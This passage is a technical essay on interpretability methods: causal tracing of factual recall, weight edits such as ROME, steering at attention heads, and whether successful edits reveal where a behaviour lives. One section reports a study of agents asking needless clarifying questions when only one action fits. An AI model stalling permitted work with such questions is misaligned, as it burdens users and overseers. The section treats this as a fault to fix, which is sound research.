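*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completes correctly. The average probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, a gap of 18.6 percentage points before rounding. These were the largest average gains from restoration:

| What the experimenters restored | Token | Gain in percentage points |
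|---|---|---|
| One state, at layer 15 | Last of the subject's name | 8.7 |
| Ten MLP outputs, centred on layer 17 | Last of the subject's name | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last of the subject's name | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs, centred on layer 32 | Last of the prompt | 8.0 |

The 8.7-point gain comes from the main text. The appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% for what appears to be the same site, which would make the gain about 6.5 points.

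The late site at the end of the prompt was expected, but the early site was a new finding, and the gap between 6.6 and 1.6 suggested that the MLP layers were important there. However, the first row describes a different kind of site from the other three. A state is the sum of contributions from many layers, so restoring it at layer 15 restores all of those contributions together. Restoring the output of a single MLP layer had a negligible effect, which is why ten were restored at a time.

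They also tested whether the MLP layers do more than pass information along. They restored a clean state at an early site while holding the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, whereas states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not produce this pattern. This is better evidence for the role of the middle MLP layers than the peak is, because it suggests that low-layer states help only if those MLP layers can process them. However, a state restored low in the stack has more corrupted MLP outputs added to it than a state restored higher up, so some of the loss could come from misleading information in those outputs.

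From these results, the paper proposed that middle MLP layers receive an encoding of the subject at the last token of its name and output facts about that subject. The outputs add up, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. The proposal is local in token position, component type and range of layers, but it does not assign each fact to one layer, and the paper conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well.

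The averages also hide differences between facts. When the experimenters picked the best run of ten MLP layers separately for each fact, the restored probability averaged 23.6%, compared with 15.0% for the best fixed site. Some of that difference comes from choosing the maximum of many noisy values, but some facts do depart from the pattern. The decisive token was "Windows" for the maker of Windows Media Player and "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found that for many of them the effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually target. Some of these peaks were at layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20.

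### Noise or another subject

An experimenter can replace the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise, for example by changing "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum". The corrupted prompt is then an ordinary sentence with its own answer, "Rome". Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts, where the two prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens but different answers. They then restored MLP outputs at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time.

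Corrupting the input with noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but substituting a different subject produced a hardly noticeable one, whether the effect was measured by probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with substitution.

One reason could be that noise removes much of the information about the subject without supplying a coherent alternative, whereas substitution supplies one, so the five restored layers have to outweigh a signal for "Rome" from all the other layers. Neither corruption obviously gives the true height of the peak.

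Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also disrupts mechanisms unrelated to the missing fact. Their evidence comes from the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, where the name-mover heads normally place an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When they swapped the repeated name for the other one, the heads attended to the newly correct name as usual. When they added noise to the repeated name instead, the heads split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21).

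Zhang and Nanda then restored a group of earlier heads that largely determine what the name movers attend to. This recovered the whole logit difference (a fraction of 1.04) when the corruption was a substituted name, but only 0.49 when it was noise. The noise had evidently damaged something that restoring the heads did not repair. They call this evidence tentative, and it concerns attention heads in a small model, so it does not show how much of the factual peak is an artefact.

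Noise can also make a behaviour look less localised than substitution does. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, substituting numbers gave a peak up to four times as sharp as adding noise did, though the two methods nearly agreed on multiplication. In a task about completing a year with a later one, the results from noise were too scattered for any heads to stand out, while substitution gave a clearly localised set. Experimenters therefore cannot correct for using noise by assuming that it inflates every peak. Zhang and Nanda recommend using noise only where no suitable pairs exist for substitution.

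The choice of tokens to corrupt also matters, because tracing can find only information that differs between the clean and corrupted runs. In the Mary-and-John task, corrupting the repeated name missed at least two of the three primary name movers. Corrupting the first mention of both names found all three under most measures, but missed the earlier heads that direct them. Similarly, noise on "The Space Needle" traces information about the subject but leaves "is in the city of" intact, so a component that processes only the relation is unlikely to show an effect.

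### The size and shape of the noise

The original study used Gaussian noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, and ran each prompt with ten different noise samples. In tests reported in its appendix, noise at one standard deviation made the total effect so small that the indirect effects were hard to detect. Uniform noise, and Gaussian noise matched to the mean and covariance of real embeddings, both gave gaps large enough for tracing, though smaller than those from the original noise.

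The last subject token might have stood out only because it was also the last corrupted token. To test this, the experimenters corrupted the following token as well. The effects shrank somewhat, but the peak stayed at the last subject token. Traces of models from 334 million to 20 billion parameters also showed an early MLP site there, although the best layers differed.

These checks are good evidence that the site does not depend on one noise distribution. But they only compare one form of noise with another, and none replaces the subject in the prompt with a different real subject, which nearly removed the peak in Zhang and Nanda's experiment.

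### Probability or logit difference

Measuring effects by probability exaggerates the difference between strong and weak sites. Suppose only two answers are possible, and the logit difference between them is +6 in the clean run and −6 in the corrupted run. Restoring site A adds 3 to the logit difference, and restoring site B adds 6.

| | Logit difference after restoring | Fraction by logit difference | Probability after restoring | Fraction by probability |
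|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | −3 | 25% | 0.047 | 5% |
| Site B | 0 | 50% | 0.500 | 50% |

Restoring B has twice the effect of restoring A when measured in logits, but eleven times the effect when measured in probability. A plot of probabilities would therefore show a single peak at B, while the two sites would look similarly important in a plot of logit differences.

Zhang and Nanda found a difference of this kind in real traces. They summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the same sum for the middle subject tokens.

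| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise corruption and logit difference as the measure, the middle tokens had the larger total. Logit difference therefore gives much weaker support than the other measure for the claim that recall happens specifically at the end of the name.

Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. The corrupted probability of "Seattle" was 0.001, so no restoration could lower it by more than 0.001. In the Mary-and-John task, Zhang and Nanda looked for two heads known to suppress the right name. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the right name's probability fell to 0.0005, and they found neither head using probability. They could still detect both using logit difference, because it has no lower bound.

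Zhang and Nanda also prefer logit difference because a head that raises the logits of all names equally has no effect on the difference between two of them, so it is not counted as part of the mechanism for choosing a name. However, the experimenter has to choose a wrong answer to compare with the correct one, and a different choice could change the result. Noise makes that choice more arbitrary, because a noised prompt has no natural answer of its own.

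### One layer or ten

A point on a plot of MLP effects usually shows the effect of restoring a window of adjacent layers. In the original study, the peak "at layer 17" came from restoring layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the network.

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the window contributes by comparing the effect of restoring its layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. As in the original study, they corrupted the input with noise and measured effects by probability. Restoring the layers together gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The peak was weak when they restored only one layer at a time.

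They suggest that the layers may jointly perform a step that none can perform alone, or that restoring them all may keep corrupted information from building up between them. The shape of the probability curve can add to the effect. If two layers each add 3 to the logit difference in the example above, restoring either one raises the probability by 0.045, but restoring both raises it by 0.498. The curve cannot be the only cause, because joint restoration usually gave a peak at least 20% higher across all the combinations tested, including those that used logit difference as the measure.

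Restoring a window of layers can localise an effect to the window as a whole, but not to a single layer within it. For example, a result might show that ten MLP outputs together recover a third of the gap, but it would not show that layer 17 recalls the fact. Zhang and Nanda advise starting with single layers and using windows only when the individual effects are small.

### A fitted constant in place of noise

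Li and Janson replaced the noise with optimal ablation, which sets the subject's embeddings to a fitted constant. On their test set for GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the right answer was 30.6% in the clean run, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. Noise lowers the probability less because it is added to the original embeddings instead of replacing them.

The constant gave sharper contrasts between attention layers at the last token of the prompt. Restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the gap with the constant, whereas the highest peak with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Single layers also had a detectable effect with the constant, and restoring layer 30, 32 or 34 alone recovered more than 8%. Li and Janson divide average effects by the average gap and do not count any rise above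 the answer's clean probability, so a few facts with tiny gaps cannot explain these numbers.

This result supports localisation, while Zhang and Nanda's substitution experiment weakened the case for it. The two are compatible because the clearest gains with the constant were in late attention layers, whereas the substitution experiment concerned MLP layers at the subject. Some caution about the constant is reasonable, since Li and Janson fit it to make the model perform as well as possible *with the component already restored*. Each site is therefore tested against a corruption chosen to suit it, which may make the peaks higher than any single corruption would.

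### What a peak locates

Suppose an MLP layer near the bottom of a network looks up "Seattle" at the last token of "The Space Needle". The next dozen layers don't change the result, and then an attention head copies it to the end of the prompt. Restoring the last subject token's state at any layer between the lookup and the copying recovers the answer. A trace of states would show a broad plateau, and the position of its peak would depend on random variation. The layer that performed the lookup would be at the start of the plateau, not necessarily at its peak.

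Restoring an MLP layer's own output gives more specific evidence about that layer, because the output contains only what the layer added. But the layer computed that output from a clean input, which may already have contained the fact. If an earlier layer retrieved "Seattle" and this layer only rewrote it in a form that later heads can use, restoring this layer's output could still produce a peak.

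A peak shows that, after this corruption, the restored state carries enough information about the subject for the rest of the network to recover part of the answer. Restoration tests sufficiency, so the intact model may have other routes to the same answer. Restoration also changes only activations, whereas a claim about where a fact is *stored* concerns weights. Hase and colleagues similarly describe tracing as a way to find where representations carry factual information during a run. Whether the peak also predicts the best layer to edit is a separate question.

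The architecture helps explain why the last token of the subject's name stands out. Each token in a GPT model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so this is the first position with access to the whole name.

### Masked diffusion models

One can test that explanation with masked diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next token and let every token receive information from every other. In June 2026, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared two such models, LLaDA and Dream, with two left-to-right models of the same size and depth, LLaMA and Qwen. The experimenters added noise to the subject, restored ten MLP layers at a time, and measured the answer's probability at the first of eight masks placed after the prompt.

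All four models share an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLP layers. In LLaDA and Dream, every token of the name can attend to the whole name, so reading order alone cannot explain the site. LLaDA is the better evidence, because Dream began training from Qwen's weights and may have inherited the pattern. A gradient-based method and ablation of MLP layers also gave the same location in both diffusion models.

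The peaks in the diffusion models were lower and more diffuse, and the paper concludes that these models spread recall over more layers and positions. Lower clean probabilities could instead explain the difference, since peaks tend to be higher for facts with a high clean probability. The experimenters therefore compared the models on facts with similar clean probabilities. The table gives the highest average fraction recovered, as a percentage, for three of the nine groups.

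| Clean probability | LLaMA | LLaDA | Qwen | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 71 | 21 | 84 | 34 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 78 | 14 | 77 | 35 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86 | 49 | 93 | 67 |

The diffusion model had the lower peak in every group. LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% as high as LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% as high as Qwen's. Differences in confidence therefore cannot account for the lower peaks. The experimenters left out facts with a clean probability below 0.1, where the fraction becomes unstable. This helps, but a fact with a probability of 0.15 in the clean run and 0.14 in the corrupted run would still pass the filter, despite the tiny difference between the two runs.

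The control compares only peak heights, and a low peak does not establish that recall is distributed. If each token of the name can encode the whole name, several positions may hold redundant full copies, and those left corrupted could interfere with the one the experimenter restores. Noise of the same relative size may also do more damage in a model where it can spread in both directions. Restoring increasingly large sets of positions together would help to distinguish these possibilities from distributed recall. The study corrupted inputs with noise, measured probability and restored ten-layer windows throughout, so nobody yet knows whether the difference would remain if the corruption substituted another subject or the effect were measured by logit difference.

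### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks, called *experts*, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Restoring the layer's output therefore restores the contributions of several experts at once. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, asked whether the recovery comes from one expert or from the selected group.

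They added noise to the subject and measured the logit difference between the true answer and a false one. They restored outputs at the last token of the prompt, unlike the early-site experiments. In each model, they used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, then tested both choices on 128 other facts, so the test results are not simply the largest values from a search.

| | Qwen3 30B | Mixtral 8x7B |
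|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer | 128 | 8 |
| Experts active per token | 8 | 2 |
| Chosen layer | 44 | 19 |
| Logits recovered by the layer | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Logits recovered by the chosen expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Chosen expert's advantage over other active experts | 0.400 | −0.175 |

In Qwen3, restoring one expert's contribution recovered 51.4% as much as restoring its whole layer. When Lu and colleagues compared this expert with others of similar router weight and scaled the restored vectors to equal length, its advantage shrank to 0.188. Restoring the same expert's contribution from a different fact changed the logit difference by −0.032, so the recovery depended on information about the particular fact.

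In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other active one. Restoring the active pair recovered 0.303 logits more than restoring randomly chosen pairs, which supports a claim about the pair but not about a single expert. The effect was not sharply localised to one layer either, as restoring layer 21 recovered slightly more than restoring layer 19 on the test facts.

Restoring a layer successfully can therefore hide different arrangements inside it. Even the Qwen3 result is partial, because 51.4% is a share of what one layer recovers, not of everything the noise removed. When Lu and colleagues restored the expert alone, the true answer never became the model's top prediction. They also held the router's choices fixed, so the experiment does not show what would happen if the router could choose a replacement. They do not claim to have found where either model stores its facts. Layer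 44 is near the top of a 48-layer model, and in an ordinary run, attention has to bring information about the subject to the last token before an expert there can use it.

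## Whether a successful edit shows where the behaviour was

Researchers often test a candidate site by editing the model there. If changing the weights or adding a vector at the site changes the behaviour, they count this as evidence that the original behaviour came from there. Hase and colleagues list more than a dozen studies that check a proposed location this way.

The argument has three premises:

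1. An edit at site S produces the intended change in behaviour.
2. Comparable edits at other sites do not.
3. The edit works through the computation that the model already used for the behaviour.

Premise 1 alone shows that S can control the behaviour. Premise 2 rules out that many other places can control it too, and premise 3 connects the edited network to the unmodified one. Even together, the premises do not show whether S computes the behaviour or only passes on a finished result, as the final state at the last position does.

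### Writing a new fact into one layer

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced the editing method ROME (rank-one model editing), partly as a test of this kind. Causal tracing had pointed to the middle MLP layers, so the experimenters changed the weights of one such layer and checked whether the model now made a new claim, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris.

ROME treats the second matrix of the MLP layer, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the vector of neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name, and the value is the layer's output, Wk. To insert a fact, the method first averages the subject's key over a small set of texts that end with its name, which gives k*. It then uses gradient descent to find a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after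 "The Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)uᵀ / (uᵀk*), where u = C⁻¹k*

C is a matrix that summarises the keys found in ordinary text. The added term has rank one, meaning it is one column multiplied by one row. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. If C were the identity matrix, a key at right angles to k* would produce the same output as before, and the output for a key made of half of k* plus a part at right angles to it would change half as much as the output for k*. With the real C, the edit has less effect along directions that are common among other keys.

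The paper tested the edit on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the new answer was more probable than the true one for 100.0% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases, which is excellent evidence for premise 1. Repeating the edit at different layers and tokens showed that it generalised best at the last subject token in the middle layers. The peak was at layer 18, near layer 15, where restoring a single state had the largest effect. The paper took this as confirmation that those layers store the facts.

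That comparison is evidence for premise 2, but it uses averages over many facts, and a claim about where the model stores one fact has to hold for that fact. The paper also conjectures that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. If that is right, premise 2 is false within the middle layers.

The formula also gives a reason to doubt premise 3. It subtracts the layer's old output for the subject, Wk*, and replaces it with v*. The new output is v* whether the old one contained "Seattle" or nothing about cities. Gradient descent has already chosen v* so that the later layers turn it into "Paris", even if other layers still supply "Seattle". The edit could therefore succeed in a layer that never held the original fact.

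### Does tracing predict where an edit works?

Hase and colleagues tested, fact by fact, how tracing results relate to editing success. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and used ROME to insert a false answer for each, editing one layer at a time at nine of the model's 28 layers. Their rewrite score is the increase in the false answer's probability divided by the largest increase possible. An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.49/0.98 = 0.5. For the same fact and layer, they also measured the fraction of the true answer's probability that tracing recovered, restoring five MLP layers at a time and taking the token that gave the highest fraction.

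If edits work best where the model stores a fact, the two numbers should rise together. At layer 6, ROME's default layer in GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. They then asked how much of the variance in rewrite scores they could predict:

| Information used for the prediction | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| The tracing effect | 1.6% |
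| Both | 94.8% |

Part of this result is a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so there was little variation left for the tracing effect to predict. The scores for paraphrased prompts are a better test, because the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of their variance and left plenty for tracing to explain. Adding the tracing effect raised the figure only to 30.3%.

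Another possible explanation is that most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit changes part of the fact. Hase and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these facts, tracing added 0.2 percentage points. They got similar results with a second dataset, with GPT-2 XL, and when they located facts by zeroing MLP outputs instead of restoring them.

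They conclude that edits succeed even at layers that do not store the fact, and suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Each layer adds to a running total, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. But they assume that a tracing peak marks the layer that stores a fact, and it may not.

This objection does not affect the case against premise 2, which does not depend on tracing. Edits to layers 1, 13 and 21 each had an average score above 96%, so a successful edit at layer 13 cannot show that the fact was held there rather than in layer 1 or 21.

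Neither method can settle which layer held the fact, because nobody has an independent record of where GPT-J's facts are stored. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for methods that remove knowledge from models, points out that treating one attribution method's answer as the truth would only measure how well other methods agree with it. It avoids this problem by fixing where the knowledge will be stored before training the model on the data.

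### Edits that resemble tracing more closely

Inserting a false fact is a different task from recovering a true one, so tracing might predict the success of some other kind of edit. Hase and colleagues tried four variants of the original task, using ROME, MEMIT (a related method that spreads the change over five layers), and ordinary fine-tuning of either one layer or five. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The last column shows the largest increase in explained variance, across the four methods, when tracing was added to the choice of layer.

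| Edit | Aim | Largest gain from tracing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gives when the subject is noised | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make it answer "Spain" when the subject is noised | 3.2 |

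The erasure result is surprising, since removing a fact would seem to require finding it. Fact forcing most resembles tracing, because both try to recover the true answer from a model given a noised subject. With fine-tuning, the tracing effect alone explained about 10% of the variance in this task, but the choice of layer also explained most of that. Hase and colleagues compared the variants and concluded that the link came from the noised input, not from the target answer or the direction of the change. Nobody needs to edit a model to handle noised names, so even this modest link has little practical use.

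Studies of other tasks have found similar mismatches. *SoK* (2025), a survey of methods for making language models forget, describes controlled experiments in which updating randomly chosen regions of parameters removed knowledge as effectively as updating localised regions. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that in one model the signal for the repeated token was strongest at layers 13 to 15, but the best edit acted at layers 10 and 12. The paper attributes this difference to timing. Ablation at a single token can reveal where the model commits to the repeated word, but to stop the loop, an edit has to keep the model from entering it.

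### Truthfulness in sixteen heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, built a case in which the evidence for localisation from editing looks very strong and then disappears. They started from inference-time intervention, a steering method by Li and co-workers that aims to make a model answer more truthfully. They used Alpaca 7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

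The method trains a small classifier on each head's output to distinguish truthful answers from false ones, and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. For each selected head, it subtracts the average output on false answers from the average on truthful ones, scales the difference, and adds it to the head's output at every step as the model writes. Wang and Veitch scored the answers by multiplying average truthfulness by average informativeness, so that a model could not do well by refusing to answer.

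They then applied the same method to 16 random sets of 16 heads. The selected heads scored significantly higher (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering at random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. This looks like good support for premise 2.

However, the method used the same activations to select the heads and to compute the vectors it added. If a classifier can barely separate true from false at some head, the difference between the average true and false activations there may be mostly noise, so the random heads might have failed because they received poor vectors. To remove this disadvantage, Wang and Veitch looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads.

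### Giving every site its best edit

They found these edits by training on pairs of truthful and false answers to the same question. Let R be the odds of the truthful answer against the false one in the edited model, divided by the same odds in the original model. Training minimises the average of

(log R − 1/(2τ))²

where τ sets how far to push. With τ = 0.1, the smallest value they used, the target for log R is 5, which means multiplying the odds by about 148. With τ = 0.5, the largest, the target is 1 and the odds rise by a factor of about 2.7.

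They first trained an update to the attention output weights of every layer, using all the heads, as the standard for how well any edit could do. It scored nearly perfectly on truthfulness and informativeness combined, far better than steering had. The original steering study had found that intervening on all heads was no better than intervening on the selected 16. The trained update shows that this was a limit of the steering method rather than a sign that the other heads had nothing to add.

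Next they restricted the update to the 16 selected heads. This tiny site gave nearly optimal control, about as good as updating all heads. But when they trained edits for the same random sets of heads that had failed under simple steering, those edits were often just as good.

Sixteen heads might give an edit too much freedom, so they also drew 24 single heads at random and trained an edit for each. Five of these edits matched the update to all heads, and none of the five heads had a classifier with high accuracy. If the draw was representative, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads could do the same (95% confidence interval roughly 95 to 415). The other 19 heads did less well, so heads do differ in how easily an edit can use them. But a successful edit to one head doesn't show that truthfulness is located there, because four other heads in this small sample passed the same test.

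### How an edit can supply the behaviour itself

The form of the trained edit explains why it can succeed at a head that had no role in truthfulness. Let r be the state that the layer would normally have produced, o the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer joined into one vector, and W_h the matrix that carries head h's output into the residual stream. Steering and the trained edit give

steering: r + α · (sum of W_hθ_h over the chosen heads)

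trained edit: r + (a · o) · (sum of W_hb_h over the chosen heads)

Steering adds the vector θ_h at head h with a fixed strength α. The trained edit replaces α with the dot product of a learned vector a and the outputs o, so its strength can change with the input. Training also fits the vectors b_h, without constraint, to whatever the later layers respond to.

Only b is limited to the chosen heads, while a covers the whole layer. An edit at "one head" therefore trains 4,096 numbers that read from all 32 heads and 128 that write through one of them. Suppose a layer had two heads that each output a single number. Head 1 outputs 1 when a question invites a common misconception and 0 otherwise, and head 2 outputs something irrelevant. Training could set a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 5). The edit would then write five units through head 2 only on questions that invite a misconception. Wang and Veitch's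 rule counts this as an edit at head 2, but the edit gets its useful information from head 1 and ignores head 2's own output.

Premise 3 is false in this example because the edit added a connection that the original network did not have. The experiment does not show how many of the five successful heads worked this way, and some edits may have needed little information about the question. Limiting a to the chosen head as well would help us find out. Wang and Veitch mention that the strength could also be constant, but they preferred the flexible version because it comes closer to the best edit at a site.

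### Reading a location from where an edit lands

Researchers still draw conclusions about location from edits. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, convert a steering vector into small weight changes to individual heads and neurons. For each component they calculate g, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the component's average output. The size of the component's edit is then

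λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

where ρ and α control how large and how sparse the whole edit is. The edits for safety and truthfulness fell mostly on a few attention heads, while those for shortening a model's reasoning fell on MLP neurons across many layers. Sun and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model encodes these behaviours in different types of component.

The argument is better than one from an arbitrary edit, since g comes from what each component outputs in the unmodified model. But the number of edited components also depends on the settings. If three components have g values of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.08, and α is 0.5, then setting ρ to 0.2 gives edits of 2, 0.2 and 0, so only two components change. Setting ρ to 0.1 gives edits of 5, 1.4 and 0.6, so all three change. Sun and colleagues chose separate values of ρ for heads and neurons by searching for those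 that most improved the target behaviour, so the pattern of edited components partly reflects what made a good edit.

A component's average output is also a poor guide to its role. A head that writes the steering vector on every prompt has g = 1, although its output is the same whether or not the model refuses. Another head might write the vector when the model refuses and the negative of the vector when it complies. If both happen equally often, that head's average output is zero, so its g is 0 and the method does not change it.

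### What equal editability leaves open

Wang and Veitch's result shows that a successful edit does not establish where a behaviour was, but truthfulness may still have a compact mechanism in Alpaca. The 16 selected heads could do all the relevant computation in ordinary runs even if edits at other heads can override them, just as an edit at one layer can override facts supplied by other layers. Ablating the 16 heads in the unmodified model would test this directly. Edits may also succeed at several sites because a computation passes through each in turn, in which case all of those sites are part of the mechanism.

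The experiment is also narrow, covering one model with 7 billion parameters, one dataset and one broad behaviour. A single counterexample shows that a successful edit does not always reveal where the behaviour was, but it cannot show how often that inference is wrong. The results for facts in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL make it unlikely that Alpaca is a rare exception.

It is harder to decide which edits are comparable for premise 2. Using the same strength everywhere may be unfair. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of direct edits to transformers, added a term to the scores that determine where heads attend. The heads' existing scores differed in scale by orders of magnitude, so one fixed strength was far too weak for some heads and far too strong for others. Scaling the term to the normal variation in each head's scores gave a usable range of strengths. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024)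 instead holds the number of trainable parameters constant when it compares localised and random choices of components.

Wang and Veitch judge each site by the best edit that training can find there. This treats all sites equally, but it may hide differences between them, because a site may be special in needing only a small or simple edit. The arbitrary maps that Sutter and colleagues studied have the same weakness. Suppose a decision is based on 3h₁ + 0.1h₂, and an edit has to raise this value by 3. Raising h₁ by 1 or h₂ by 30 does this. With no limit on the size of the edit, the two sites are equally good, but with a limit of 5, only h₁ works.

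Plotting success against the size of the edit, as one would plot faithfulness against the number of components, would show this difference. It would still not establish premise 3, because h₁ might be constant across ordinary prompts.

### Constant vectors at selected and random heads

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, provide evidence that site matters when the edit is simpler. They trained vectors to add to 3% of a model's heads. The vectors are the same for every input and token, so they cannot adapt their strength to the question as Wang and Veitch's edit can. Unlike the averages used in steering, they also do not depend on how well a classifier can separate true from false at a head, which makes the comparison with random heads fairer.

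Yin and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the heads. The table gives percentage accuracy on TruthfulQA, where the model must give the truthful option a higher probability than the false ones. "Classifier" is the selection rule from the steering method. LoFiT's own rule trains a scaling factor on the task for every head and picks the heads with the largest changes.

| Model | No edit | Random heads | Classifier | LoFiT's rule |
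|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 31.5 | 55.2 | 56.7 | 60.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 28.4 | 46.6 | 57.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.1 | 54.3 | 56.5 | 56.7 |

Editing the heads LoFiT selected worked better than editing random heads in all three models, but the margin was large only in Llama 2 7B. Random heads achieved 61% of the gain from LoFiT's heads in Llama 2 7B, 82% in Gemma and 91% in Llama 2 13B. Across three tasks and three models, average accuracy was 73.4% with LoFiT's heads and 69.4% with random ones. On a set of puzzles about family relationships, random heads were slightly better in Llama 2 13B.

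LoFiT's rule selects heads by how useful it is to change them, so its advantage shows that some heads are better places to edit, but is weak evidence about where the behaviour was before the edit. The classifier's advantage is more relevant, because that rule uses only the unmodified model. It also fits a detail in Wang and Veitch's results. Even with trained edits, their selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers, but not on answers the model wrote itself. Wang and Veitch suggest that the heads may affect what the model "knows" without being special for what it writes, and warn that this is not rigorous evidence of localisation either. The two studies also use different models and edits, so the scoring method may not be the only reason their results differ.

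### Training part of a network or all of it

If the behaviour is at the proposed site, editing only that site should have a practical advantage, because it leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, tested this on agents that ask needless questions. For example, a user asks the agent to send the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft, although only one fits. Five of the 13 model families they tried were suitable because, given clear requests, they sometimes asked a question and sometimes acted.

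In each of the five model families, with a suitable choice of direction and layer, changing one coordinate turned 72% to 100% of needless questions into actions. These figures come from pushing the coordinate well past its typical value in episodes where the model acted. Setting it to that typical value converted only 12% to 20% of the questions in four families, but 75% in Phi-4.

They then trained two updates per model with the same data and settings. One changed only a band of layers around the site, and the other changed all layers. In Qwen2.5 3B, the band update had 3.3 million trainable parameters and the full update had 15 million. To pass, an update had to at least halve both the number of corrections made by a simulated overseer and the overseer's total workload. It could lose no more than 10 of about 100 legitimate questions and no more than 5 points on a general test. The table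 shows how many training runs passed.

| Model | Band around the site | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Of the five models, only Qwen gave the result that supporters of localised editing would hope for. Both updates greatly reduced the overseer's workload, but the full update also removed 11 to 14 legitimate questions. In the other four models, the full update was the better choice. The band update stopped Gemma from asking any questions, even when a request was ambiguous. Phi-4's failures are less clear-cut, because its workload was low to begin with and the band update removed at least 61% of its errors in every run.

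A failed edit is as hard to interpret as a successful one. In Gemma, training a band of three layers did not teach the model the corrections. Training 8 to 12 layers did, but only as a rule never to ask questions. The model kept asking legitimate questions only when the band covered 18 of its 26 layers. The decision may still pass through the original site, and the narrower bands may lack the capacity to learn when a question is appropriate. Zavattari and colleagues proposed two rules for predicting which models would suit a localised update, one based on the geometry of the directions and the other on the depth of the site, but both failed on new models.

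The comparison also changes both the location and the size of the update. Qwen's success might come from training fewer parameters, regardless of where they are in the network. Training an equally wide band elsewhere would distinguish between the two explanations and test premise 2.

The same project found a behaviour caused by the prompt rather than the weights. In 45% to 67% of episodes, three models asked a legitimate question, received the answer, and asked again. Zavattari and colleagues found that the prompt for the next step did not include the agent's earlier question. When they added it, the problem disappeared in both models they tested. A weight update could have trained the models never to ask twice, and its success would have wrongly suggested that the fault was in the network.

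## Whether a direction that works is one the model uses

Adding one vector to a language model's activations can make it write more formally even if the model itself doesn't represent formality along that direction. Weight edits have a similar problem, since an edit can succeed in a layer that never held the original fact. The problem is worse for directions because a single state with 4,096 dimensions contains infinitely many of them, while a model with 32 layers has only those 32 to edit.

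### Extracting and adding a steering vector

The usual recipe starts with pairs of prompts that differ in one trait. For formality, one prompt might ask for a professional email about the quarter's results, and the other for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. The researcher runs the model on both, saves the state at a chosen layer (usually at the last token), and averages the differences:

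v = average over pairs of (h for the formal prompt − h for the informal prompt)

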